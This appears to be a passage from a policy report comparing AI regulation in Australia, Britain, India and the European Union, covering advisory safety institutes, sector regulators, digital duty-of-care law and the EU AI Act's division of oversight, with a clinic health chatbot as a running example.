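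In other cases, a law covers the harm but the regulator cannot reach the party responsible. The maker of a nudify app may be anonymous or based overseas, and may ignore the Australian regulator. The September draft of the duty of care law, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), dealt with this by targeting app stores and search engines, which are far easier to find. Under the draft, the commissioner can order app stores to remove an app and search engines to remove links to it if satisfied on reasonable grounds that the app was designed mainly to generate fake nudes, or that people mainly use it for that.

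The same approach works in finance, where regulators hold a bank responsible for a supplier that the regulators can't reach. The approach has two limits. First, the draft's test covers only apps whose main purpose or use is to make fake nudes. A general image generator that occasionally makes them would come under the duty of care instead. Second, a party in the middle can remove or restrict a product but can't retrain the model. The institute's advice doesn't close this kind of gap, though the regulator for frontier AI companies that the government announced in November may close part of it.

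The institute can do the most when a regulator has the power to act but not the technical skill. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that in November 2026 Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work. She said regulators need to examine platforms and AI systems for themselves. The institute could lend the commissioner its testers for this work, which would be cheaper than a separate laboratory for every regulator.

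Inman Grant asked for stronger powers as well as stronger skills. The two are hard to separate, because a borrowed expert may still have no way to inspect a system. The duty of care law should help. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists provisions on investigative powers, data access for researchers and "sock puppet identities" (invented user accounts). The commissioner could obtain a company's records and the institute could help interpret them, if confidentiality safeguards allow the commissioner to share them.

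### What ministers have promised to fix

On 20 July 2026, ministers announced five AI safety priorities and gave each a lead minister. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* lists them as follows.

| Priority | Lead minister | Task announced in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Communications | Pass a law that makes companies build in safety and address potential harm |
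| Privacy | Attorney-General | Consult on a second round of reform to data protection law |
| AI safety at work | Employment and Workplace Relations | Pursue it as one of five priorities in an existing three-sided forum on AI and employment |
| Consumer protection | Assistant minister for competition and Treasury matters | Examine options on risks such as surveillance pricing and agentic commerce |
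| Automated decisions by federal agencies | Attorney-General | Develop a framework to regulate them better |

The tasks differ in how much they commit the government to. Only the first was a promise to legislate, and the government had already published its proposal in May. Consulting, examining options and pursuing a subject in a forum can all end without a new rule. A worker whose employer uses AI to set an unsafe pace still depends on existing workplace law, and a person whose data went into a model depends on privacy law that the government wants to modernise.

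The duty of care is now law, but it takes effect about a year after its passage, according to Stan. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that by early December 2026 the commissioner could already issue removal and blocking notices for nudify services, and platforms faced higher penalties for ignoring removal notices. Services with a low risk of harm fall outside the duty. The communications minister, Anika Wells, gave the websites of a café and a bookkeeper as examples. A clinic's website might seem similar, but adding a chatbot that answers sick people could raise its risk.

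The law may not last in its present form. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The United States ambassador argued that vague definitions of harm, together with large penalties, would push platforms to censor lawful speech. That objection has some force for social media, where platforms can delete more posts to reduce their risk, but less for nudify apps, where there is little lawful speech to protect.

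Six ministers endorsed the July priorities, but the health minister was not among them. The release says the list is not exhaustive, and the health department has its own review, so the omission does not mean that nobody is working on medical AI. But it leaves the clinic's patient dependent mainly on whether the Therapeutic Goods Administration classifies the chatbot as a medical device.

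## Why choose an advisory hub over an AI-specific law?

In September 2024, fifteen months before it published the National AI Plan, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, and asked the public what kind of law should impose them. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the consultation paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, described the country's regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" to deal with the distinct risks of AI.

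Under the guardrails, an organisation would have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, test a system before release and monitor it afterwards. It would have to make sure people could intervene in the system, knew when they were dealing with AI, and had a way to complain. It would also have to keep records, share information with others in the value chain, and show that it had complied before putting the system on the market. Anyone training a very large model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to tell the government.

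### One chatbot under three kinds of law

The department set out three ways to make the guardrails compulsory. For the clinic's health chatbot, these options differ mainly in who could enforce the rules and against whom.

The first option was to adapt existing laws one sector at a time. For example, the health department would add the guardrails to medical-device law, and Treasury would add them to consumer law. If the firm sold its chatbot as a symptom checker, the Therapeutic Goods Administration could require the firm to meet the guardrails before supplying the chatbot. If the firm sold it as a booking assistant, medical-device law might not apply, and the patient's protection would depend on whether Treasury had made a similar change to consumer law. The developer of the underlying model would probably have no new duties, because many existing laws apply to organisations that use AI and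 not to those that build it.

Under the second option, Parliament would write the definitions and guardrails once, in a framework act. They would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. The chatbot firm would then be subject to the same guardrails under medical-device law and consumer law, and a firm with an investment chatbot would be subject to them under financial law. Existing regulators would enforce them with their current powers and penalties. The guardrails would still not apply to the developer if none of the amended laws covered it.

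The third option was an economy-wide AI act, enforced by an independent regulator. The act could exempt products that other laws already covered well, and the department gave medical-device software as an example. The Therapeutic Goods Administration would therefore keep regulating the symptom checker. The AI regulator would oversee the developer, and also the booking assistant if its use counted as high-risk. Before release, the developer would have to test its model, address the risks of its customers' foreseeable uses, and tell the chatbot firm about the model's limits. If the chatbot then wrongly told a sick patient to rest in bed, the firm would have to report the failure to the developer.

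### How Australia came to rely on existing law

The consultation lasted four weeks. According to Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October.

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, chaired by a member of the governing Labor Party, backed the third option a month later. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) called for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses. The act would define high risk by principles and a list of examples, expressly including general-purpose models such as large language models. In *Dissenting report*, two opposition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, criticised the government for doing nothing about the threats from AI. But they wanted any framework to protect security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting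 new jobs and productivity growth.

Productivity became the main argument against the guardrails. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, published an interim report in favour of using existing laws. Pollock (2025) reported in *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* that the commission expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade and warned that badly designed rules could reduce the benefit.

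The government took a similar view in the National AI Plan that December and dropped the guardrails and the act, at least for the time being. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, told Region (2025) that the guardrails were on hold and that existing law would serve in the short term. In the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. In November 2026, the government announced plans for a regulator of frontier AI companies, the Associated Press reported.

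The fullest defence of the December decision is in the Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), though the report can't have caused the decision because it came out on 19 December, after the plan (Dawson and Amir, 2026). The commissioners proposed that each agency first carry out a "gap analysis", reviewing how people use AI in its field, what extra harm this may cause, and whether existing law already deals with it. The government would turn to AI-specific law only as a last resort, where it could neither adapt existing rules nor write adequate technology-neutral ones.

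### The case for existing regulators

Supporters of the hub point first to the expertise of existing regulators. The Therapeutic Goods Administration has spent years deciding what counts as good evidence that a device is safe, and a new AI regulator would have to learn this or borrow it. Existing law may also need less repair than the 2024 paper suggested. The administration's review found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, although terms such as "manufacturer" might need amendment. Treasury had the same doubt about "manufacturer" in consumer law, where the term helps determine which businesses in the AI value chain owe duties to a customer.

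A regulator may have the right law and still not use it. In 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources warned that under the first option some regulators might put AI reforms aside because they had other priorities, too little money or too few technical staff. The institute can help with technical skills, but it cannot give regulators more money. Even some industry groups wanted them to have more. DIGI, an association of digital companies, told the commission that the government should fund regulators to work out how far existing laws already cover AI.

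Relying on existing law may also spare companies from meeting the same requirement twice. Medical-device makers already manage risks and test their products, and Westpac, a large bank, pointed out that many financial rules apply whether or not a bank uses AI. The commission objected that the guardrails prescribed processes, so a company could pay to complete every step without making its customers any safer.

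This argument is strongest for a company that works in one sector. One act would be simpler for a company that sells AI to hospitals, banks and schools if three agencies would otherwise each write their own version of the same guardrail. Parliament can also limit duplication by exempting products that other laws cover, as the department proposed for medical devices.

According to the Productivity Commission, the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council of Australia, Amazon and National Australia Bank were among those that favoured delaying mandatory rules until the gap analyses were complete. The Australian Information Industry Association said uncertainty about new law had already created a "wait-and-see" effect that reduced investment. Other companies mainly wanted clarity. MYOB, which makes accounting software, asked who in the supply chain would be legally responsible and what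 "high-risk" would mean. Montu, a healthcare company, feared excessive regulation but thought that an absence of clear rules "creates risks of its own".

Putting the guardrails on hold removed only some of these companies' uncertainty. A company that doesn't know how privacy law applies to its chatbot still won't know after the government abandons an AI act. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, the digital risk specialist Malcolm Thatcher said the government had "dropped the ball" and left organisations exposed.

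To show the economic harm regulation can do, the commission cited research on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. After it took effect, European firms stored 26% less data relative to American firms, and investment in technology ventures fell by 24%. One study found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the global market. The commission acknowledged that most of this evidence covers only the short term. The research is a good reason to avoid burdensome rules in general, but it is little help in deciding whether a rule should mention AI, because the privacy law is technology-neutral. It applies to personal data whatever software a company uses.

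Speed is harder to judge. A regulator can publish guidance on a new kind of chatbot in weeks, without waiting for Parliament, and can revise it when the technology changes. An AI act would need drafting, a vote and a regulator with staff. But guidance cannot create a duty that the law doesn't contain. If legislation has to change, an AI act may be faster, because otherwise several agencies must each find the gaps in their laws and take separate amendments through Parliament. The department expected the first option to take longer to cover the whole economy.

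Relying on existing law also avoids having to define AI in a statute. The department's proposed definition covered a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which could include a spam filter as well as a frontier model. The law's scope would therefore have depended mostly on the term "high-risk", and the Reserve Bank of Australia sought clarity on that term in its *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. The commission objected that the government might treat every general-purpose model above some unspecified threshold as high-risk, including common tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Senate committee saw covering such models as the purpose of the law.

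A technology-neutral rule can avoid this dispute. In 2024, for example, Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of someone without consent, whether the images were real or fake, so nobody has to prove that a program counts as AI. But existing laws contain difficult definitions too, such as the intended medical purpose that makes software a medical device.

### The case for AI-specific law

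The main argument for an AI act is that some problems fall outside every existing regulator's remit. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, told the commission that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that applying any existing law to them is "extremely difficult". It wanted an overarching act to make the other laws usable. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) was more cautious, but also warned of harms that current law may not adequately remedy.

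The commission replied that the government should find the gaps before trying to fill them. Otherwise it might write ten guardrails, discover that existing law already covered six, and leave companies to work out how the guardrails and existing law fit together. The Human Technology Institute, a research body at the University of Technology Sydney, wanted a quick, high-level gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. In September 2025 it called for a "proactive regulatory response", according to the university's own account, UTS (2025). The commission rejected the parallel approach because the guardrails proposed in 2024 had been designed without any gap analysis.

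The commission's reply is persuasive for many uses of AI, where a review may find that a small amendment is enough. It is less persuasive as applied to model developers. The department had already written in 2024 that Australia had few rules on the upstream development of AI, in contrast to gene and nuclear technology. A review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration is unlikely to resolve a problem outside therapeutic goods.

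Many of those who opposed waiting thought AI was moving too fast for a series of reviews. The commission says the participants who disagreed with business groups about delay included the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the United Workers Union, the media workers' union, and the safety advocates Good Ancestors and Global Shield Australia. The Law Council supported gap analyses but had reservations about pausing legislation in the meantime.

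An AI act could also impose duties before a model's release. Adapting existing laws can do this only in sectors where regulators already check products in advance, such as medicine. Most other regulators have to wait for harm, and by then a flaw in a popular model may have spread to many products. The strongest objection is that compulsory tests do not ensure safety, because a developer can run a poor test, record the result and release the model anyway. That is a better reason to choose the tests carefully and let a regulator reject weak ones than to make testing voluntary, since a developer under no obligation could skip testing altogether.

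Foreign companies are a further difficulty because Australia imports much of its AI. The institute depends on their voluntary cooperation, whereas an act could make safety duties a condition of supplying a model in Australia. The commission, however, argued that Australia should be a "regulation taker" and follow international standards, because a developer is more likely to accept rules it already meets elsewhere. Companies could release their products late, or not at all, in a small market with unusual rules. The commission also found no single standard to follow. At the end of 2025, places with broad AI laws, chiefly the European Union, produced about 35% of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, while those with no AI-specific legislation in force produced 49%.

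One of the commission's examples helps the case for an act. The commission accepted that technology-neutral law isn't always enough, and pointed to cars, which must meet Australian design rules before anyone may import them. A frontier model resembles an imported car in that a foreign company designs it, Australian users cannot inspect it, and the same defect appears in every copy. The comparison is imperfect because customs officers can stop a car at a port, while a model can reach users over the internet. But the comparison suggests that the commission's "last resort" may be appropriate for frontier developers even if it is unnecessary for most uses of AI.

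### Can advice work if regulators can ignore it?

The remaining objection to a hub is that regulators may ignore its advice. American agencies have long faced this problem because Congress often splits one job among several of them. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) compares ways such agencies can work together, including consultation, agreements and direction from the president.

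Consultation brings one agency's knowledge into another's decision, and its effect depends on what the deciding agency must do with the advice. Some rules say only that an agency "may consult" others, which it could usually do anyway. Stronger rules require the agency to respond to the advice. When the US environment agency writes certain pesticide regulations, it must ask the agriculture and health departments for their views. If they reply within thirty days, it must publish their comments and its response. The federal energy regulator faces a stricter rule when it licenses hydropower dams. It must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with the law, in which case it must publish its reasons. In some other cases, an agency cannot act until another one agrees.

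Australia's institute is near the weak end of this range. The Therapeutic Goods Administration could ignore its advice on health chatbots without explaining why. Giving the institute a veto would go too far, since people who test models could then overrule people who understand patients. A duty to reply in public would leave the decision with the health regulator but make good evidence harder to ignore. Freeman and Rossi suggest that a government can adopt such a duty as good practice even where the law doesn't require it. They also recommend consulting early, because agencies tend to defend decisions they have already made.

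Agencies can use agreements to divide work and share information. In 1954 the US food and drug regulator and the trade regulator agreed that normally only one of them would act against a company over its advertising of prescription drugs. A similar agreement could decide whether Australia's health or consumer regulator leads on a misleading health chatbot. But courts generally can't enforce these agreements, and agencies sometimes neglect them. In 2006, nine US agencies agreed to coordinate their permits for power lines on federal land, but companies still had to go from one agency to the next and faced long delays. Three years later, with help from the White House, the agencies signed a second agreement with clearer lead agencies, timelines and a single record of each application.

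Central direction can succeed where agencies disagree or do not want to cooperate. A president can order agencies to work together, set their deadlines and settle their disputes. But presidents have less control over independent regulators, and the agencies still have to carry out the work. Australian ministers can use a milder tool, "statements of expectations", which set out what the government wants a regulator to prioritise. In 2024 the government planned to use these statements to promote good practice on AI. Ministers could also use them to tell regulators to prioritise the institute's findings, which the institute cannot do itself.

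All of these tools organise powers that agencies already have. If no Australian regulator can make a foreign developer hand over its test results, better consultation among ten regulators won't produce them. Coordination is a good remedy for a problem that several bodies share, but a poor one if none of them has authority over it. Freeman and Rossi also find that merging agencies can waste expertise and may simply move the old conflicts inside one organisation, which is a reason not to move every AI problem to a new regulator.

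### Combining a hub with new law

A government can have both an advisory hub and an AI-specific law. In its April 2026 response to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI to electricity as a general-purpose technology. Australian states regulate electricity through dedicated safety laws, and general consumer law also covers faulty appliances such as kettles.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, supports the institute but objects to treating it as a replacement for law. She was a member of the expert group on the guardrails, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), and in December 2025 she was one of three academics who called the government's decision to drop the guardrails a major reversal. Seven months later, she described the institute as "a critical step" while urging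 the government to legislate a digital duty of care.

The easiest combination to adopt would keep existing law and require regulators to respond publicly to the institute's advice. This would need little or no legislation and would show when regulators neglected the advice, but it would do nothing about developers. Adding a framework act would give regulators common definitions, which would help companies that work across several sectors. But regulators still couldn't act against developers beyond their existing powers, and each sector's law would still need amending.

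The arguments on both sides best support a narrow AI law for developers of the most capable general models, with sector regulators still in charge of how people use them. The usual reasons for relying on existing regulators are weak for these developers, because no sector regulator specialises in training frontier models and a new law would duplicate few existing duties. Such a law could also meet the commission's own test for a last resort. The institute could then test models for the new regulator and explain the results to sector regulators. Australia could adopt duties that foreign developers already meet in larger economies, to keep them in the market.

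A narrow law would still need a careful definition of "developer". The definition proposed in 2024 included anyone who builds or adapts AI "models and applications", so it would have covered both the company that trained the model and the small firm behind the clinic's chatbot. If Parliament wanted to regulate only the company that trained the model, it would need a narrower definition, and the chatbot firm would remain under health and consumer law.

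The broader act that the Senate committee wanted would protect the patient even if the chatbot counted as a booking assistant and so fell outside medical-device law. Whether the act is worth the extra cost depends on how many dangerous products sector-specific laws miss in this way. The commission is right that gap analyses are the best way to find out. But the case for waiting depends on agencies finishing them soon, and in December 2025 the commission was still urging the government to start some of them.

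## How do the United Kingdom, India and the European Union divide the work?

The British government decided to rely on existing regulators in 2023, more than two years before Australia did, so its experience gives some idea of what Australia can expect. India chose a similar arrangement in November 2025. The European Union instead set out its division of work in law. The three differ in who tests frontier models, who handles the harm that people suffer when they use AI, who resolves overlaps between regulators, and what anyone can compel a company to do.

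### Britain's five principles

The British approach comes from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It gave regulators five principles to interpret and apply in their own fields. SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024) lists them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Contestability means that people can challenge decisions an AI system makes about them.

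The principles are not law, so a regulator can apply them only as far as its existing powers allow. Britain's medicines regulator could use the safety principle to decide what evidence to ask for from the maker of a symptom checker. But the principle would not bring a chatbot within medical-device law if the maker sold it as a booking assistant. DSIT considered a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but chose to see first how regulators managed without one.

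Thirteen regulators could easily interpret the same five principles differently. DSIT therefore proposed central functions inside government to monitor how well the arrangement worked, assess risks that cross sectors, look out for new ones and help companies find out which rules apply to them. A team called the Central AI Risk Function took on the risk assessment. The government was already setting it up in early 2024, along with a register of AI risks, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

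This team is separate from the AI Security Institute, which tests models, whereas in Australia one branch of a department does both jobs. The British split lets the testers concentrate on testing, but it adds a step between a laboratory finding and the regulator that needs it.

There is little public evidence of how well the risk function handles that step, and what exists isn't encouraging. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them.

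### What British regulators delivered

In February 2024, DSIT asked leading regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, and most did. The medicines regulator announced the AI Airlock, a scheme in which it works with companies to determine what evidence an AI medical device needs. The Financial Conduct Authority explained how its existing rules matched each of the five principles. The plans helped companies see what each regulator expected. But each regulator wrote about its own remit, so the exercise was unlikely to reveal much about problems that no regulator's remit covered.

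In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, judged the white paper on coverage, capability and urgency, and found significant gaps. For example, nobody comprehensively oversees the use of AI in recruitment, and an uneven network of bodies oversees education and policing. Parliament was still receiving similar complaints years later. One witness said in published evidence that education regulators have no explicit remit over how schools use technology, and that regulators in general lack the resources and powers to deal with AI.

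The institute remained unconvinced. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said it had described the government's approach as chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The gaps in coverage are a more serious criticism than public opinion, which is poor evidence that a regulatory system fails.

Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, but none dedicated to it. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, records a February 2026 hearing where three of these regulators gave evidence on their powers and resources. They were Ofcom, which covers communications and online safety, the Information Commissioner's Office, which covers data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Computer Weekly reported calls for more money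 and closer cooperation.

The committee's main criticism in September was that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability down the AI value chain to the organisations that deploy their products. British laws that might cover AI mostly apply when someone puts a system to use. In the clinic case, the developer's contract might leave the chatbot firm responsible for bad advice, and the firm's contract might pass some of that responsibility to the clinic, which knows least about how the model works. The committee argued that whoever is best able to prevent the harm should be responsible for it.

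The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says that regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of a system whose risks are unacceptable. This is too sweeping for medical devices, which may need approval before they can be sold, but it fairly describes most other fields.

In a written answer of April 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government wants to regulate the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use because the technology has so many applications. Australia's government gives much the same reason.

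### How Britain handles overlaps

Four of the regulators settle some of their overlaps through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which cannot give its members orders. Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF launches Thematic Innovation Hub* (2025) describes it as a voluntary body, founded in 2020, made up of Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority.

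In April 2024 the forum launched a pilot advice service for companies whose questions concerned more than one of its four regulators. A firm offering an AI financial adviser, for instance, could ask about financial rules and data protection together instead of going to two regulators separately. In October 2025 the forum began work on AI agents.

AI agents are a good test of sector-based regulation. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, an account of the forum's March 2026 paper, explains that agents can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once. For example, someone might tell an agent to read their bank statements, move their savings and compare prices online. The four regulators did at least map the problem together before a large scandal forced them to.

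Most of the evidence that the forum works comes from the forum itself. Its chief executive, Kate Jones, wrote in DRCF (2026) that the hub had achieved its aim of serving as a bridge between innovators and regulators. In its plan for 2026–27, the DRCF promised research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of the regulatory measures for managing them. These projects are sensible, but they do not show that the forum has prevented harm.

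The forum would also be of limited use to the clinic's patient. The medicines regulator isn't a member, so the forum's four members could agree on how data protection and consumer law apply to the chatbot and still leave open whether it counts as a medical device. The forum's advice service is for companies, so a patient who doesn't know where to complain would have to choose among the individual regulators.

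### Britain's institute tests with permission

The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the strongest part of the British system. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called it an internationally recognised centre of expertise in testing, research and evaluation. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes its "rigorous evaluations" of the latest generation of models in October, after work with leading developers and the American government.

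The tests have given ministers findings they could hardly get elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the institute found two OpenAI models had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. A government that learns this from its own specialists can warn hospitals and banks without waiting for the company to explain the danger.

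But developers choose whether to cooperate. At a summit in Bletchley Park in November 2023, they agreed to let the institute test models before release. By the following year, it reportedly could not access some of them, and Computer Weekly noted that a committee of MPs was concerned. The institute's position has improved since then, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation still guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company thinks it is safe, the company's view prevails, because the institute is not a regulator.

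### Britain's postponed AI law

British governments have twice moved towards a law for frontier developers. In a 2024 passage that DAC Beachcroft quotes, the Conservative government said that highly capable general-purpose systems had "the least coverage by existing regulation", because existing rules dealt better with deploying models than with developing them. It considered new duties on developers but did not legislate before losing that year's election.

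The Labour government that followed went further. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and promised to give the institute a statutory footing. None of this had become law by December 2026. Expert witnesses to the human rights inquiry criticised the government's approach as deregulatory, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

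In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill that would ban some uses, require advance approval for others, and create an independent regulator with power to punish companies. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. Most concern work done before a model's public release or shortly after. Britain has no legal power to demand access to a model or halt a deployment, and it requires neither safety evidence before release nor incident reports. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for open-weight models, which developers cannot take back after release because anyone can copy them.

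In its 20 November reply to the human rights committee, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that common international principles should come before a dedicated AI law. There is no timetable for a bill. Burnham hopes to agree the principles, to be called the Manchester Compact, with other G20 countries in November 2027. He has also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which, unlike the voluntary forum, can settle disputes between departments.

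On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release. Constantin reports that Reynolds told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took that step, and that no single country could pass such a law alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026), a news agency report of the same interview, also quotes him as saying that passing a law is "not as easy" a remedy as it sounds. More specifically, officials feared that a new regulator could make the institute lose its early access to American models.

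The fear is reasonable, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China and have no obligation to the institute. But if the government won't legislate for fear of losing voluntary access, it will have more to lose by making the tests compulsory as they improve. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That depends on whether developers value the British market more than they dislike the rules, which nobody has tested.

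The government is nevertheless seeking some new powers. In October it said it would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it tabled an amendment on 19 October, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

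Such a clause would fit poorly with Reynolds' argument, because it would let the government compel the same foreign companies whose goodwill it wants to keep. Ministers may think that a reserve power over security will offend developers less than a test before every release. Burnham has accepted that the bill doesn't fully address the wider problems of AI, and it would probably do nothing about a chatbot that tells a sick patient to go to bed.

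### India's central group and expert committee

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. Like the British and Australian plans, the guidelines rely on existing law. They do not create an AI regulator or impose penalties. PIB's government summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes a framework of seven principles, or "sutras", that puts innovation ahead of restraint.

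The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) set out a more elaborate central structure than Britain planned. An AI Governance Group, advised by a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, would provide strategic oversight, and an AI Safety Institute would handle technical validation and safety research. Ministries and sector regulators would apply the recommendations in their own fields. The central bank, for instance, would still be responsible for banks that use AI to approve loans.

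In the case of the clinic's chatbot, the safety institute could study how models answer sick people. The expert committee could advise that existing rules don't cover the chatbot's developer, and the governance group could ask the health ministry to respond. The health authorities would still have to find a legal basis for any order to the developer. The guidelines cannot give any of the central bodies statutory powers.

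The ministry set up the central group in April 2026 under a slightly different name, the AI Governance and Economic Group. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* describes it as a high-level body of ministries that will be India's "central institutional mechanism" for developing and coordinating AI policy. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the group is to coordinate policy across ministries, assess how AI affects jobs, draw up a ten-year plan for deployment, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" categories.

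Neither Britain nor Australia has asked its central body to sort AI applications into categories like these. If the group put health chatbots in the "pilot" category, ministries could ask hospitals to try them on a small scale before offering them to everyone. Such trials could reveal failures that don't appear when a model is tested on its own. But the group would need good evidence to choose the right category, and a private clinic might ignore a category that isn't backed by law.

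The ministry announced the expert committee on 13 April, according to Tech Observer. Its members include professors from the Indian Institutes of Technology in Madras and Gandhinagar, and people from industry. The committee will follow developments abroad and identify regulatory gaps. According to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), it will advise the group on policy design, regulation and India's part in international discussions.

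Critics have focused on who is missing from the central group. IAPP reports that the ministry left out the telecoms, competition, data protection and securities regulators and the Reserve Bank of India, among others, even though the guidelines had recommended the group partly to align regulators' work with that of ministries. Leaving them out also weakens the search for gaps, because a regulator that hears complaints from bank customers or phone users will often notice a gap before a professor does.

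One argument for keeping regulators out of the group is that a central bank or competition authority needs some independence from ministers, which a seat in a government-led group could compromise. Regular consultation would give the group the same information without that risk. It is not yet clear whether India will consult regulators this way.

There is little public evidence about results. The group and the committee were only about eight months old in December 2026, and it is hard to tell how much the safety institute tests frontier models. India has shown it can set up the central bodies in its plan fairly quickly, but there is no good evidence yet that these bodies have changed what a regulator does or prevented a particular harm.

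### The European Union's division by law

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities in the 27 member states oversee most of the systems that companies build with those models.

This division resembles Australia's distinction between upstream risks and downstream harms, but the boundary is in a different place. A missing safety instruction in the clinic's chatbot is a fault in the system, so a national authority would normally deal with it. Under Australia's definitions, the same omission is an upstream risk.

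In the European Union, developers of frontier models have the first duty to test them. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. Britain's institute may well have more testing experience, but the AI Office can fine a developer that refuses access.

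The Act gives firms that build products on general-purpose models a right to information that they lack in Australia, Britain and India. Under Article 53, a model's provider must give these firms enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. The documentation must describe the tasks the model is meant for, the uses its provider allows, how to connect it to other software, and the kind of data it was trained on. Providers may protect trade secrets, and the duty doesn't apply to many free open-source models.

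The firm behind the clinic's chatbot would benefit, though perhaps less than it hoped. The documentation might include a warning that the model is unsuitable for medical advice without further safeguards. But the developer may never have checked whether the model suggests toast and rest before asking about diabetes, so the documentation probably wouldn't mention that mistake, and the firm would still have to test its own product.

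### When the same company makes the model and the product

Article 75 of the Act covers companies that build a product on their own model. Under the original version, the AI Office could supervise such a product itself, because a fault might lie in either the model or the product and it would make little sense to split oversight of one company between Brussels and a national authority. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, strengthened this rule. Since 2 August, the AI Office has had exclusive competence in the cases the rule covers and new enforcement tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

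*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists border control authorities and financial institutions among the exceptions, which are cases that national authorities still handle. This lets a financial supervisor that already knows a bank continue to oversee the bank's AI.

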